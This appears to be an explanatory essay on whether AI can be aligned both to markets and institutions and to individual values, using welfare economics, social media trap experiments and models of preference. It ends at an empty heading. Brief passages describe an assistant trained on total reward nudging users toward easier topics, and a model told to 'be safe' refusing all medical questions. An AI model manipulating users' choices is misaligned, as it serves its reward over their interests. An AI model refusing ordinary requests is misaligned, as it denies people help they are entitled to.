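# Can AI be aligned both to markets and institutions and to individual human values?

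## What it means to align an AI to a market, an institution or a person

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human goals or values. The phrase came into use around 2016 among researchers worried about future machines more capable than people, and it now also covers ordinary products such as chatbots and the recommender systems that pick the posts in a social media feed. Several parties have a stake in how such a product behaves: the company that trains the model (the provider), any company that builds it into an app for its own customers (the operator), the app's users, and people who never use the app but are affected by it. These parties often want different things, so an instruction to follow "human values" does not settle most of the hard cases.

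Jha, Svarc and Bagiński point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) that alignment is a relation between two things. Anyone who uses the word therefore needs to specify what has to match what. Some researchers mean that a model does its assigned tasks reliably. Others mean that a deployed system doesn't worsen social problems such as polarisation, or that a future superhuman system won't pursue its own goals at humanity's expense. These aims can conflict. Training a model to state fewer falsehoods makes it more reliable and reduces misinformation, but a researcher who fears AI takeover may object that it also makes a possibly hostile system more competent. The conflict between markets and individual values concerns products already on sale, so it involves reliability and social effects more than takeover.

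### Pursuing a target and choosing one

Alignment has a technical part, making a system pursue a given target, and a normative part, choosing the target. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) classes the familiar training methods as technical. One of them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of what people picked. Whether the training worked is a technical question, but developers also face the normative questions of whose comparisons to collect and whether to ask people to pick the kinder answer or the more accurate one.

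Engineers probably can't build a steerable machine now and leave somebody else to load the values later, because the technical half of alignment isn't cleanly separate from the normative half. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a number, which suits an ethic of maximising total happiness better than an ethic of rights, since a right forbids certain acts however good the total. Engineers who let a system learn values from data still face normative choices, because they have to decide whose behaviour goes into the data and whether to leave out cruel and reckless people.

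*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes two difficulties that remain after a target is chosen. One is epistemic, because it is hard to find out what people actually want and what an action will cause. The other is dynamic, because the target changes over time.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects to splitting alignment into technical and normative problems because, he argues, identifying the normative part doesn't provide a method for resolving it. He instead draws on the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may not do what the principal wants. Delegation to an AI can go wrong because the formal objective misses what the principal wanted, because the principal can't see or check what the system does, or because there are several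 principals and the system serves some at the expense of others. Predictive policing has all three problems. It uses arrest records as a proxy for crime, the developers and police know things about the system that the people being policed do not, and the neighbourhoods most affected have the least power to correct it. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve this.

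The split is still useful, though LaCroix raises a good question about who gets to choose. We still need a name for what they choose, and the usual term is the "alignment target", meaning whatever an AI system is built to serve.

### Four candidate targets

One possible target for alignment is what buyers reward. A provider that follows the market builds whatever brings in more subscriptions, advertising income or business contracts. These reflect willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for something, which depends on her wealth as well as on how much the thing matters to her. Companies mostly don't observe even that, and instead use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what matters. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces one chain of proxies, in which a user's wish for connection becomes engagement metrics for the recommender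 system, daily active users for the company, and quarterly revenue for investors.

A second candidate is what an institution requires, whether the institution is the provider, the operator or the state through its laws. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives three aims: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage. OpenAI concedes that these aims can conflict, and it settles conflicts among instructions by a chain of command. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the corresponding document for the Claude models, is similarly layered, with operators adjusting the model within Anthropic's bounds and users adjusting it within the operator's. Suppose an airline tells its customer-service bot not to discuss the weather. Anthropic wants Claude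 to comply even if a traveller asks about a storm, much as a new employee would, on the assumption that the airline doesn't want to seem to be forecasting delays.

The third candidate is the individual user's values, which can be interpreted in several ways. The system could follow her instructions literally, act on what she meant by them, or do what is good for her regardless of what she said. If she asks for help with a crash diet, each interpretation may lead to a different answer.

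Finally, an AI can be aligned to what a public decides, for example by a vote or through a citizens' assembly. This overlaps with institutional requirements, because a democratic statute is a public decision that reaches a company as a legal requirement. The two differ in who decides the content of the model's rules. A company that complies with the law may still have written nearly all of them itself.

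Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish between direct and social alignment, a distinction that applies across this list. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it, including the provider. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Their running example is Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it also increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, he has a direct alignment problem because he specified his goal too narrowly. If he learns of it and carries on, the same software is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

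The difference between the two kinds of alignment is externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation. Social alignment doesn't require eliminating them. A system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having if society would accept that balance of benefit and harm.

Ideally, society would have a complete ranking of all the options, and the AI would pick the highest one available. Korinek and Balwit don't expect to get such a ranking. People disagree, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few modest-looking conditions, only a dictatorship can always turn individual rankings into a coherent social one. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking based on broad agreement. For example, nearly everyone might prefer A to both B and C but disagree about whether B is better than C. A system counts as socially aligned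 if it never contradicts this partial ranking.

Near-universal agreement is a workable but weak standard. It covers things like saving lives, but much less of what people argue about with chatbots and feeds, such as how flattering an assistant should be or how much of an evening it should take up. The larger the group, the less its members agree on. An externality can also fall on a system's own customers. Korinek and Balwit count tricking consumers into a purchase as one such harm. A user who hasn't been tricked but still uses a product more than she would like is a harder case.

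### Three kinds of evidence about what a person wants

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot for an hour every night. When the app asks, she calls it useful. Then one weekend she looks back over the past year and wishes she had spent those evenings with friends. Her behavior, her answer to the app and her later reflection are all sensible ways to find out what she wants, but they give different results, even though she never lied.

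Her nightly visits are evidence of a revealed preference, one that an observer infers from what a person does: buying, clicking, staying. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model of choice that AI researchers most often use for such inferences:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

The probability that she makes choice *c* grows exponentially with the benefit *U* that she expects from it. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β rises she makes fewer mistakes. If her only options each evening were the chatbot or a friend, and she opened the chatbot nine times in ten, the odds would be nine to one, so the chatbot must be worth more to her by ln 9 / β, or about 2.2 units if β is 1. A company that trusted this calculation would give her more time with the chatbot.

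But if β is −1, which describes a person who tends to pick what is worse for her, the same nine evenings in ten show that the *friends* are worth 2.2 units more. Her behaviour fits both readings equally well, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a bias towards simpler explanations can't separate the sensible reading from the perverse one. Nobody thinks she chooses badly in everything, but habit, shyness or having friends who work nights could also produce this record. Edelman and colleagues object more generally that revealed preferences mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, without showing which is which. The record also doesn't show how she values options she never had.

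Her answer to the app is a stated preference, one that a person reports when asked. Unlike watching her, a survey can cover things she has never had the chance to choose, but it only gets answers to the questions it includes. She said, correctly, that the chatbot was useful, but she wasn't asked what she was missing. Training on human feedback relies largely on this kind of evidence, since the people who compare answers report which they prefer.

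The weekend thought points to a reflectively endorsed value, a standard for choosing that a person would still uphold after informed thought. Anthropic's constitution uses a similar idea when it describes acceptable reliance on Claude as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

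Nobody observes what she would uphold after informed thought, and somebody has to decide what counts as informed, so this last kind of evidence isn't simply the best. Economists have tried to clean up preferences by imagining full information or by excluding choices that people make under addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that every such repair adds an unstated judgement about what is good for people, which can't be derived from the preferences themselves. (They would rather record what a value is about and why someone holds it, in what they call thick models of value.) The same objection applies to reflection. Her thinking on one gloomy Sunday doesn't count as informed thought, and given another month she might conclude that the chatbot got her through a bad winter and that she has nothing to regret.

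### Can a person, or a market, be wrong about what is valuable?

The dispute about evidence rests on a metaethical dispute about what value is. The question is whether being valuable is just being preferred, or whether a person, or a whole market, can want something and be mistaken about its worth.

If value is preference, the normative half of alignment reduces to measuring preferences and aggregating them, where aggregation means any procedure for turning many people's preferences or values into one decision or objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this programme preferentist, because it aligns a system with one person by satisfying her preferences and with many people by satisfying their aggregate preferences. They think most current practice follows it, whether or not anyone has defended it. On this view, a market can go wrong by counting the rich more than the poor or by ignoring bystanders,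 but not merely because people buy worthless things, since whatever they steadily want when informed has value to them.

If people can be mistaken, no amount of data about their choices can settle what an AI should be aligned to. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) takes this view. It traces human motives to evolutionary pressures that favoured short-term survival and tribal cohesion, adds that institutional incentives can lead to systemic failure, and concludes that AI should not serve aggregated preferences at all. The obvious worry is who decides what counts as an aspiration and what counts as a flaw. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives that worry as a reason for the chain of command, arguing that a company that trained its models to obey only instructions the company judged good for society would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

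An intermediate position is that a person can be mistaken by her own standards. The woman with the chatbot holds a standard that her evenings fall short of, and she would say so, even if there is no objective law of friendship. This position is weaker than the claim that values are facts, but it is enough to make revealed preference an unsafe target. Even a deferential company seems to need it. In the same document, OpenAI commits itself to optimising for user benefit and not for "revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site", a distinction that can't be drawn by measuring time alone.

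Answering the metaethical question does little to settle who should choose. Even if there are truths about value, an AI can only follow somebody's beliefs about them, and thoughtful people will continue to disagree, so they still need a fair way to live together. The answer does determine which evidence to trust. If value is preference, good records of people's choices and answers may be enough. If people can be mistaken about what is valuable, somebody has to leave room for reflection and argument, and accept the risk of paternalism that this brings.

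### What it would mean to reconcile the targets

People who ask whether AI can serve both markets and individual values may have any of three things in mind.

The targets sometimes coincide, so that the assistant that earns the most is also the one its users endorse on reflection. For example, there is no conflict to reconcile when a programmer pays for working code, gets it and is glad of it. But this requires that the buyer can judge what she is getting and can leave if she dislikes it, and that there is no hidden harm to bystanders. Edelman and colleagues aim for this more broadly, with AI systems and the institutions around them both aligned to what people value. Korinek and Balwit consider a shortcut, an operator so altruistic that his goals are the same as society's, but note that he becomes a dictator if he misreads what society wants.

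Or one target might limit another. For example, a company might pursue revenue only within bounds set by law or users' rights. Korinek and Balwit cite the European Union's data protection regulation as an example of such rights. Limits require much less agreement than coincidence does, because people can agree on a few prohibitions while disagreeing about nearly everything else. They also achieve less, because the company still pursues revenue within them, and a chatbot can obey every rule and still take up all of someone's evenings. It also matters which target limits the other. In Anthropic's layered arrangement, the institution mostly limits the person, though Anthropic also lists some user entitlements that operators cannot override.

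The remaining possibility is that each target governs a different domain. Buyers might decide which photo-editing tools survive, the user might decide how an assistant talks to her, and a public might decide whether a court may use AI in sentencing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a version of this. They would hold many systems to different standards, each fitting the system's social role and open to negotiation among the people it affects, rather than align one powerful system with the preferences of humanity. Korinek and Balwit likewise leave some choices free by agreement, such as how to design a new product. The difficulty is deciding where one domain ends and another begins. A general-purpose assistant may draft an advertisement and hear about a divorce an hour later, and someone has to decide when it stopped being a consumer product and became something closer to a counsellor.

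## How markets combine people's values

A market combines many people's wants into one outcome without anyone adding them up. Suppose ten people want time on the same computers, which can supply 190 units. Nine of them have an income of 10 each and want an AI tutor. The tenth has an income of 100 and wants an AI tool that manages her investments. Computing time is the only thing on sale, so everyone spends her whole income on it. Each person's benefit, or utility, is the logarithm of the units she gets, so each extra unit helps, but less than the one before. Going from 10 units to 20 is worth as much to her as going from 50 to 100.

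### From choices to a price

Each person has nothing else to spend her income on, so at a price of *p* she buys her income divided by *p*. The ten incomes total 190, so the ten people together demand 190/*p* units.

The price settles at 1, the only price at which the buyers want exactly the 190 units that exist. The nine pupils then buy 10 units each, so tutoring gets 90 units, and the investor buys 100. At a price of 2, the buyers would want only 95 units, so half the machines would stand idle and their owners would cut the price to find customers. At a price of 0.5, they would want 380 units and would outbid one another.

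Economists call this a competitive equilibrium, in which everyone buys what suits them best at the going price and supply equals demand. The market aggregates ten people's wants into one division of the machines, but that division also depends on their incomes. If the investor's income doubled to 200, the price would rise to about 1.53, tutoring would shrink to 59 units and her tool would grow to 131, even though nobody wanted tutoring any less.

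### What people can learn from a price

The classic objection to having an administrator divide the machines instead is that even a sensible one couldn't know enough to do it well. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the facts about people's preferences and the available resources are scattered among millions of people, in fragments that are often incomplete and contradictory. He granted that someone who had all these facts could find the best use of the resources by pure logic, but nobody has them all.

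Much of this is what Hayek called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing unused. A committee of experts may know more science than either of them, but it doesn't know these things. Statistics can't fill the gap, because compiling them requires lumping together items that differ in location or quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

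Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot, who still has to fit her plans to everyone else's and can use prices to do so. In his example, the price of tin rises because either a source of supply has disappeared or somebody has found a profitable new use for the metal. People who use tin start to economise without needing to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never thought about tin. Hayek didn't claim that the result is perfect, but he was impressed that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone giving an order.

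The argument carries over well to AI products. No provider could have guessed that a particular beekeeper needs help with a grant application this week, but if the help is for sale, she can buy it without persuading the provider that beekeepers matter. But prices reduce what people need to know by leaving out buyers' reasons. The price of computing time rises in the same way whether nine pupils have exams coming up or one investor has more money to spend. Somebody deciding how to save tin can ignore why its price rose, but somebody judging whether AI serves people's values needs to know the reasons behind the demand.

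### What the first welfare theorem guarantees

The best-known formal result in favour of markets is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which holds that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) sets out the theorem's assumptions. There must be a market for everything that affects people's welfare. Buyers and sellers must take prices as given. People must have well-defined preferences and always be able to gain from a little more of something. Nobody's dealings may have unpriced effects on anyone else.

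To prove this for the ten people, suppose some other division of the 190 units made one pupil better off and nobody worse off. The pupil's new share must cost more than her income, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new share must cost at least as much as what they bought, because otherwise they could have bought it and used the change to get something they liked even more. So the new division costs more than 190 in total. But the 190 units cost 1 each, so no such division exists.

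Efficiency is a weak standard, though. Giving everybody 19 units is also efficient, since any change would hurt someone, and so is giving the investor all 190. The theorem rules out waste but gives no reason to prefer one efficient division to another. Its assumptions also never hold exactly. Hammond (1997) notes that economists usually acknowledge barriers to competition, missing markets and poor information, but still use the perfectly competitive model as an ideal that may approximate reality.

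### The weights behind a market outcome

Of all the efficient divisions, which one does a market reach? Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

$$\max \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{\text{marginal utility of income of person } i}$$

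Here *x* is what a person gets and α is her welfare weight, or how much her well-being counts in the sum. The marginal utility of income is how much one more unit of money would benefit her. Extra money benefits a rich person less than a poor one, so the rich person's weight is larger.

In the example, someone with income *m* buys *m* units and has utility ln *m*, so one more unit of income is worth 1/*m* to her. Her weight is the inverse of that, *m*, so it equals her income, which is 10 for each pupil and 100 for the investor. The weighted sum is highest when weight divided by units is the same for everyone, as it is at the market outcome, where 10/10 equals 100/100.

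If one unit moves from the investor to a pupil, the pupil gains ln(11/10), or about 0.095, and the investor loses ln(100/99), or about 0.010. If everyone counted equally, the transfer would be well worth making, because the gain is more than nine times the loss. But under the market's weights, the pupil's gain counts as 0.95 and the investor's loss as 1.005, so the weighted sum falls. With equal weights, everyone would get 19 units, so 171 would go to tutoring and 19 to the portfolio tool.

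Nobody picks these weights, and Negishi's proof shows where they come from. He starts from an arbitrary set of weights and finds the division that maximises the weighted sum. That calculation also yields prices, at which some people's shares cost more than they can pay. With equal weights, for instance, a pupil's 19 units cost 19 and she has only 10, while the investor pays 19 and has 81 left over. Negishi's procedure lowers the weight of anyone whose share costs more than their income and raises the weight of anyone whose share costs less. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights makes everyone's share cost exactly what they have, and those are the market's weights.

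Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on Negishi, concludes that the desires of the people with the least need get the greatest weight. That fits the example, but it relies on comparing one person's utility with another's, and utility has no natural unit. Doubling all the numbers on the investor's utility scale would halve her weight. To claim that the market counts her ten times as much as a pupil, one has to assume that doubling their computing time does each of them the same amount of good. The shape of utility matters too. If it rose with the square root of computing time, her weight would be only about 3.2 times a pupil's. In every case she would still get 100 units, because her share depends on her money.

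This is a complaint about incomes rather than markets, as a defender of markets may point out. If all ten people had an income of 19, the same market would give tutoring its 171 units. That is a good argument for dealing with poverty directly, but a provider deciding which product to build has to sell to people with the incomes they have now.

### Where the guarantee fails

Externalities are the most familiar market failure. Suppose the computers run on a diesel generator next to the pupils' houses. The price of computing time doesn't include the harm from the fumes, so the investor buys more than she would if she had to pay for that harm. All ten people might be better off with less computing time and some compensation for the pupils. The standard remedy is a tax on the fumes.

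Markets also fail when buyers can't judge what they are buying. Tutoring is especially prone to this, because pupils who need a tutor often can't tell a correct explanation from a merely plausible one. Perrier describes a version of this problem specific to AI, in which sellers can cheaply generate convincing certificates of quality. Buyers then can't tell authentic goods from fraudulent ones, and both sell at the same price. In that market, an honest tutoring company can't charge more than a dishonest one.

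The theorem also takes people's preferences as fixed before they buy anything, but a seller may be able to change them. If the portfolio tool sends its owner alarming alerts until she feels she has to check it every hour, she will pay more for it, and the market will efficiently satisfy a want that the seller created. Perrier classes this as an externality that works through attention and beliefs, and points out that it can cause real losses even when prices are low. It is harder to deal with than the fumes, because a good music teacher also changes what her pupils want, and nobody thinks she owes them compensation. To distinguish the teacher from the alerts, somebody has to judge whether to trust the buyer's earlier or later preferences, and they can't determine that from her spending.

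Having no money is different, because it breaks none of the theorem's assumptions. Add an eleventh person to the example who badly needs a tutor and has no income. She buys nothing at any price, so total demand is the same as if she didn't exist. Her welfare weight is zero and the outcome is still efficient. (Negishi's proof avoids the case by assuming that everyone has some income.)

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note that billions of people can't meet their essential needs. They argue that AI developed in an economy that isn't aligned with human wellbeing is unlikely to be aligned with it either. This inference is too general, since a state can buy computing time for its schools and laws can restrict what companies sell. But it holds for anything left to the market alone, because the market gives zero weight to the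 values of people with no money to spend.

### A product that its users would pay to lose

People can also suffer an externality because they don't buy something. When all of someone's friends are on a social media platform, staying off it leaves her worse off than she would be if the platform didn't exist. She may then join even though she wishes nobody had invented it, and by joining she makes it a little harder for the next person to stay away.

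Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this effect for TikTok and Instagram in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. Economists usually value a free product by asking how much money people would need to give it up. That method compares using the product with going without it while everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn and colleagues added a comparison with a campus where nobody uses it.

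The researchers asked active users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and set up the payments to reward honest answers. Each student accepted or rejected a series of offers until the researchers had narrowed her price to a $20 range. She knew that a computer would generate the actual payment and that, if selected, she would receive it only if she had accepted a lower offer. Exaggerating her price therefore couldn't increase her payment, and it could lose her a deal she wanted.

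In the first step, each student chose only for herself. In the second, she gave her price assuming the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at her university to deactivate. In the third, she chose whether to deactivate everyone's account, including her own, and the researchers would compensate the others. For the second and third steps, the researchers described a large study that would go ahead only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at her university.

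| Average for active users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when the others have been asked too | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

On average, a TikTok user is $24 worse off using it along with everyone else than she would be on a campus where nobody used it. If she quit alone, she would lose another $55, leaving her $79 worse off. So she stays on TikTok, even though she would pay to have it gone. An economist who saw only the $55 would conclude that TikTok was making her life better. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have paid something for the collective shutdown.

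Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps to check whether the students just disliked technology companies or other people staring at phones. Map app users put a large positive value on the market as a whole. In the social media experiments, the researchers also asked users who wanted a platform gone why they stayed. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of these Instagram users and 40 per cent of these TikTok users mainly feared missing out. When the researchers included students who don't use the platforms, the average payment for a shutdown rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram, though the Instagram sample contained only 25 non-users.

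The exact sums are uncertain. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably like the platforms more, though 39 per cent of the Instagram users who refused still said they would rather live in a world without Instagram. Students thought the mass Instagram deactivation had about a 45 per cent chance of going ahead. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 60 per cent would have paid for four weeks without it on campus. A month's break may be more appealing than abolition. The experiment is good evidence that such traps exist and can be large, but weaker evidence about how many people are in one.

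Sellers have a reason to make these traps worse. Bursztyn and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that a company can raise demand by making life without its product more unpleasant. Their example is TikTok hiding comments from people without an account. (Some of these researchers have since founded a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.) UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026), which describes research on how these traps form, adds that influential people can start the process, whether they have a huge following or are just well known on one campus.

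The same thing could happen with AI assistants, though these experiments didn't cover them. A student who would rather write her own essays may still subscribe to a chatbot once her classmates' polished work raises the standard.

### When an AI does the choosing

In all of these cases, the person who chooses also bears the consequences. When people send AI agents to shop for them, the agent makes the choice instead. Perrier restates the first welfare theorem for such an economy by separating the entity that decides from the one whose welfare counts. A plain tool neither makes decisions nor has welfare that counts. A delegate, such as a purchasing agent, decides on behalf of a human principal, but its own welfare is not counted. The model also allows for AI systems whose welfare does count, though Perrier does not claim that any current system qualifies.

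The gap between what the delegate pursues, *U*, and the principal's actual welfare, *W*, is the divergence *D* = *U* − *W*. Perrier derives a limit on the harm it can do:

$$W(\text{best choice}) - W(\text{delegate's choice}) \le 2 \max |D|$$

Suppose one of the pupils has an AI agent pick her tutor. The agent has learned her tastes from her star ratings, and she tends to rate flattering tutors highly. If the agent's score for each tutor is always within 3 points of what that tutor is really worth to her, then at worst it overrates a flatterer by 3 and underrates the best tutor by 3, which leaves her 6 points worse off than with the best tutor. This limit holds only if the scores and her welfare are on the same scale, and it is hard to check how far off the scores are because nobody can observe her welfare directly.

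Perrier proves that a market equilibrium in this economy is still efficient if seven conditions hold. Two of them are close to the old assumptions about price-taking and well-behaved preferences. The others cover things that the classical theorem left implicit:

- Society settles whose welfare counts before any trading starts.
- Any rights that bear on people's autonomy have a price, an assigned holder or institutional protection.
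- Each delegate either shares its principal's objective or faces a cost that brings its choices into line with hers.
- Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or preferences without paying compensation or coming under some form of governance.
- Buyers can verify where a product came from, how good it is, who is liable for it and whether it is aligned.

The proof uses the same budget argument as before, with a longer list of goods. The result reduces to the classical theorem if every AI is only a tool, rights are fixed, and verification is complete.

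If one of these conditions fails, the outcome may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The condition on delegates is also demanding, because an agent that chooses what its principal would have chosen is already aligned with her, at least in its purchases. The theorem therefore assumes aligned agents and gives no reason to expect that markets will produce them. Something else has to align the agents first, and Perrier suggests liability, audits and disclosure of the reward models behind them. The amendment doesn't change incomes either, so a perfectly loyal agent with 10 to spend still gets only 10 units.

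### Goods that a price may misrepresent

The welfare theorems rest on a principle that economists call consumer sovereignty, which holds that each person is the judge of what is good for her and that the economy should produce what people choose to buy. The principle is appealing because nobody gets to overrule anybody else's tastes. The failures above are reasons to correct a market so that it follows people's wants more closely, but some philosophers object to selling certain things at all, even in a market that works perfectly.

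Elizabeth Anderson argues in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* that people who care about freedom and autonomy should accept stricter limits on markets, because there is more than one kind of value. *Anderson's criticism of markets*, a Pomona College course handout, outlines her argument. People value things in different ways, and markets are the best institution for only some of these ways. Putting certain things on the market can make it impossible to keep valuing them in the other ways. Anderson understands freedom as access to a wide range of significant options for expressing these valuations, so a society may leave its members freer by restricting what they can sell.

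A market in votes illustrates the third step. Satz (2023) imagines one in which the traders are fully informed, have equal market power and end up better off by their own preferences, and she still finds it ethically troubling. Part of the value of a vote is that everyone has exactly one, and a citizen who refuses to sell hers can't preserve that value if other people trade theirs.

Michael Sandel makes a related argument in an essay quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *The Places Markets Shouldn't Go* (2012). He argues that some good things "are degraded if turned into commodities", so a society has to work out how to value health, education or family life before it can decide whether to leave them to the market. He considers these moral and political questions. Sandel also worries that the more things money can buy, the worse it is to be poor, but that is again a complaint about incomes, which redistribution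 could address. The worry about degradation would remain, because a market in friendship would be just as odd among equally rich people.

A defender of markets can answer that refusing to put a price on something doesn't make it less scarce. If the ten people decide that computing time should not be for sale, they still have only 190 units and need another rule for dividing them. First come, first served favours people with free mornings. An official who decides by need will favour those who describe their needs well. An equal split gives everyone 19 units, and a vote might give nearly everything to the nine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi, whose alternatives to markets include reciprocity among people in symmetrical relations and redistribution by a central authority. Each of these alternatives also gives some people's wants more weight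 than others', usually less openly than a price does. They also lose information, because a pupil who gets 19 free units and needs only five has no reason to say so.

This reply is right about computing time. Paying for a portfolio tool doesn't obviously change the tool, and anyone who wants to abolish the price should offer the others a better allocation rule. The reply is less convincing against Anderson. She can agree that giving each citizen one vote is also an allocation, but she argues that it expresses something about citizens that selling votes would destroy. Whether a particular good is like votes in this way has to be argued case by case, and the answer isn't obvious for some AI products, such as companions and tutors for small children.

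A purchase is evidence of what someone wants once a product is on the market and other people have it. Sales data therefore can't settle whether the product should be on the market at all, which is the question Anderson and Sandel raise. Defenders of consumer sovereignty would leave that question to individuals too, since anyone who thinks companionship shouldn't be for sale is free not to buy it. But the TikTok users were free not to use the app, and they used it even though, on average, they would have paid to be rid of it.

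## How an individual's values can be stated to an AI

Purchases are limited evidence of what a person values, so she might do better to tell the AI directly, which requires putting her values into a form it can use. Suppose the woman who talks to a chatbot every night wants an assistant to help plan her evenings. She could rank the options, with friends first, the chatbot second and television third. She could write down a principle, such as "friendship matters to me". Or she could describe what she pays attention to when she spends an evening well, such as whether she finds out how a friend is really doing. Edelman and colleagues call these approaches preferences, values-as-text and thick models of value, and argue that the first two aren't good enough.

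### Ranking the options

A preference ordering shows which options a person would choose over which others. If the ordering meets certain conditions, a utility function can represent it by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. This is convenient for developers, who can train a machine to maximise a number.

One of the conditions is that she can compare any two options, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people always can. In their example, somebody must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, yet not find them equally good. If she did find them equal, a slightly lower risk of poverty in the democracy would make her prefer to stay, but she may find the choice just as hard. A utility function can't represent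 her position, because it gives each option a number, and one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another.

An assistant could instead keep separate scores for freedom and security, and rank one option above another only if it does at least as well on both. Staying might score (9, 2) and moving (2, 9). Staying with slightly less risk, at (9, 3), ranks above staying at (9, 2), but neither can be ranked against moving. Without a method like this, the system guesses how she would compare the two values and may steer her towards a country or career she hasn't chosen.

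A ranking also leaves out her reasons. Like a record of her behaviour, it can't show whether ambition or social pressure shaped her choices. For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues this is the deeper problem, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. An assistant that has only the ranking can't tell how she would want it extended to options she has never considered. A more flexible utility function doesn't help. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more. But a function that scores that exact sequence of purchases as one and everything else as zero fits just as well, and it is useless for her next shopping trip.

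The easiest way to manipulate a ranking is to change what people choose, as the portfolio tool did with its alerts. This is one reason choices are a poor measure of how much people benefit, as Edelman and colleagues argue, following the economist Amartya Sen. An AI system could change people's choices without anyone intending it. Suppose an assistant gets an average reward of 9 for trivia questions and 5 for tax questions. If its developers trained it to maximise total reward across conversations, it has an incentive to nudge the user towards trivia. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this an incentive to manipulate the context.

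### Writing down a principle

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now state many of their models' values in ordinary language. Ordinary language lets a person write down almost anything, including her reasons, and change it later without learning any mathematics. For example, "Friendship matters to me because my family is far away" includes a reason, which no ranking does.

But a written instruction may not settle what the AI should do. Edelman and colleagues imagine a model that is instructed to be helpful. A student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without answering, and each response would fit the instruction. If a developer then adds "but be safe", the model might start refusing every medical question, which nobody could have predicted from the text.

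People can also easily fill free text with slogans. "Family Values" may stand for a considered position on child welfare or just for loyalty to a political party. In a long conversation, the AI may suggest a value that the user accepts without much thought, and it is then recorded as her own.

A defender of free text can reply that the model should ask her what she meant. Edelman and colleagues answer that a model with no account of what a value is can't tell when it has asked enough. This seems too strong, since friends learn one another's values by talking, without defining what a value is. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, make a more modest objection. They accept that developers might get good behaviour by telling a model to be "wise" and relying on its understanding of the word, but then nobody could check which values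 it was applying.

### Describing what a person attends to

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is thick, while "better" is thin because it describes almost nothing. A thick model of value restricts what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, without specifying which values anyone should hold.

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that a person uses in choosing and that aren't merely instrumental. For example, a person choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend needs one that is open and wants one that is intimate. Of these criteria, only intimacy is a value, because she wants to uphold it. The researchers record each value on a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to.

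People who say they value honesty can end up with different cards and discover that they mean different things by the word. One person attends to how strong her evidence is, another to how a listener might misread her, and a third to whether her words feel true as she says them.

The cards also omit how much she would give up for intimacy, and they exclude opening hours, which an assistant needs to know before it books a table. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values in this format are harder to manipulate, because people can pick up a slogan from a rousing speech but can't easily learn from one what someone who lives by a value attends to. The argument is plausible for outside campaigners but less reassuring about the cards' writer, which in their procedure is a language model.

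### Can preferences be repaired?

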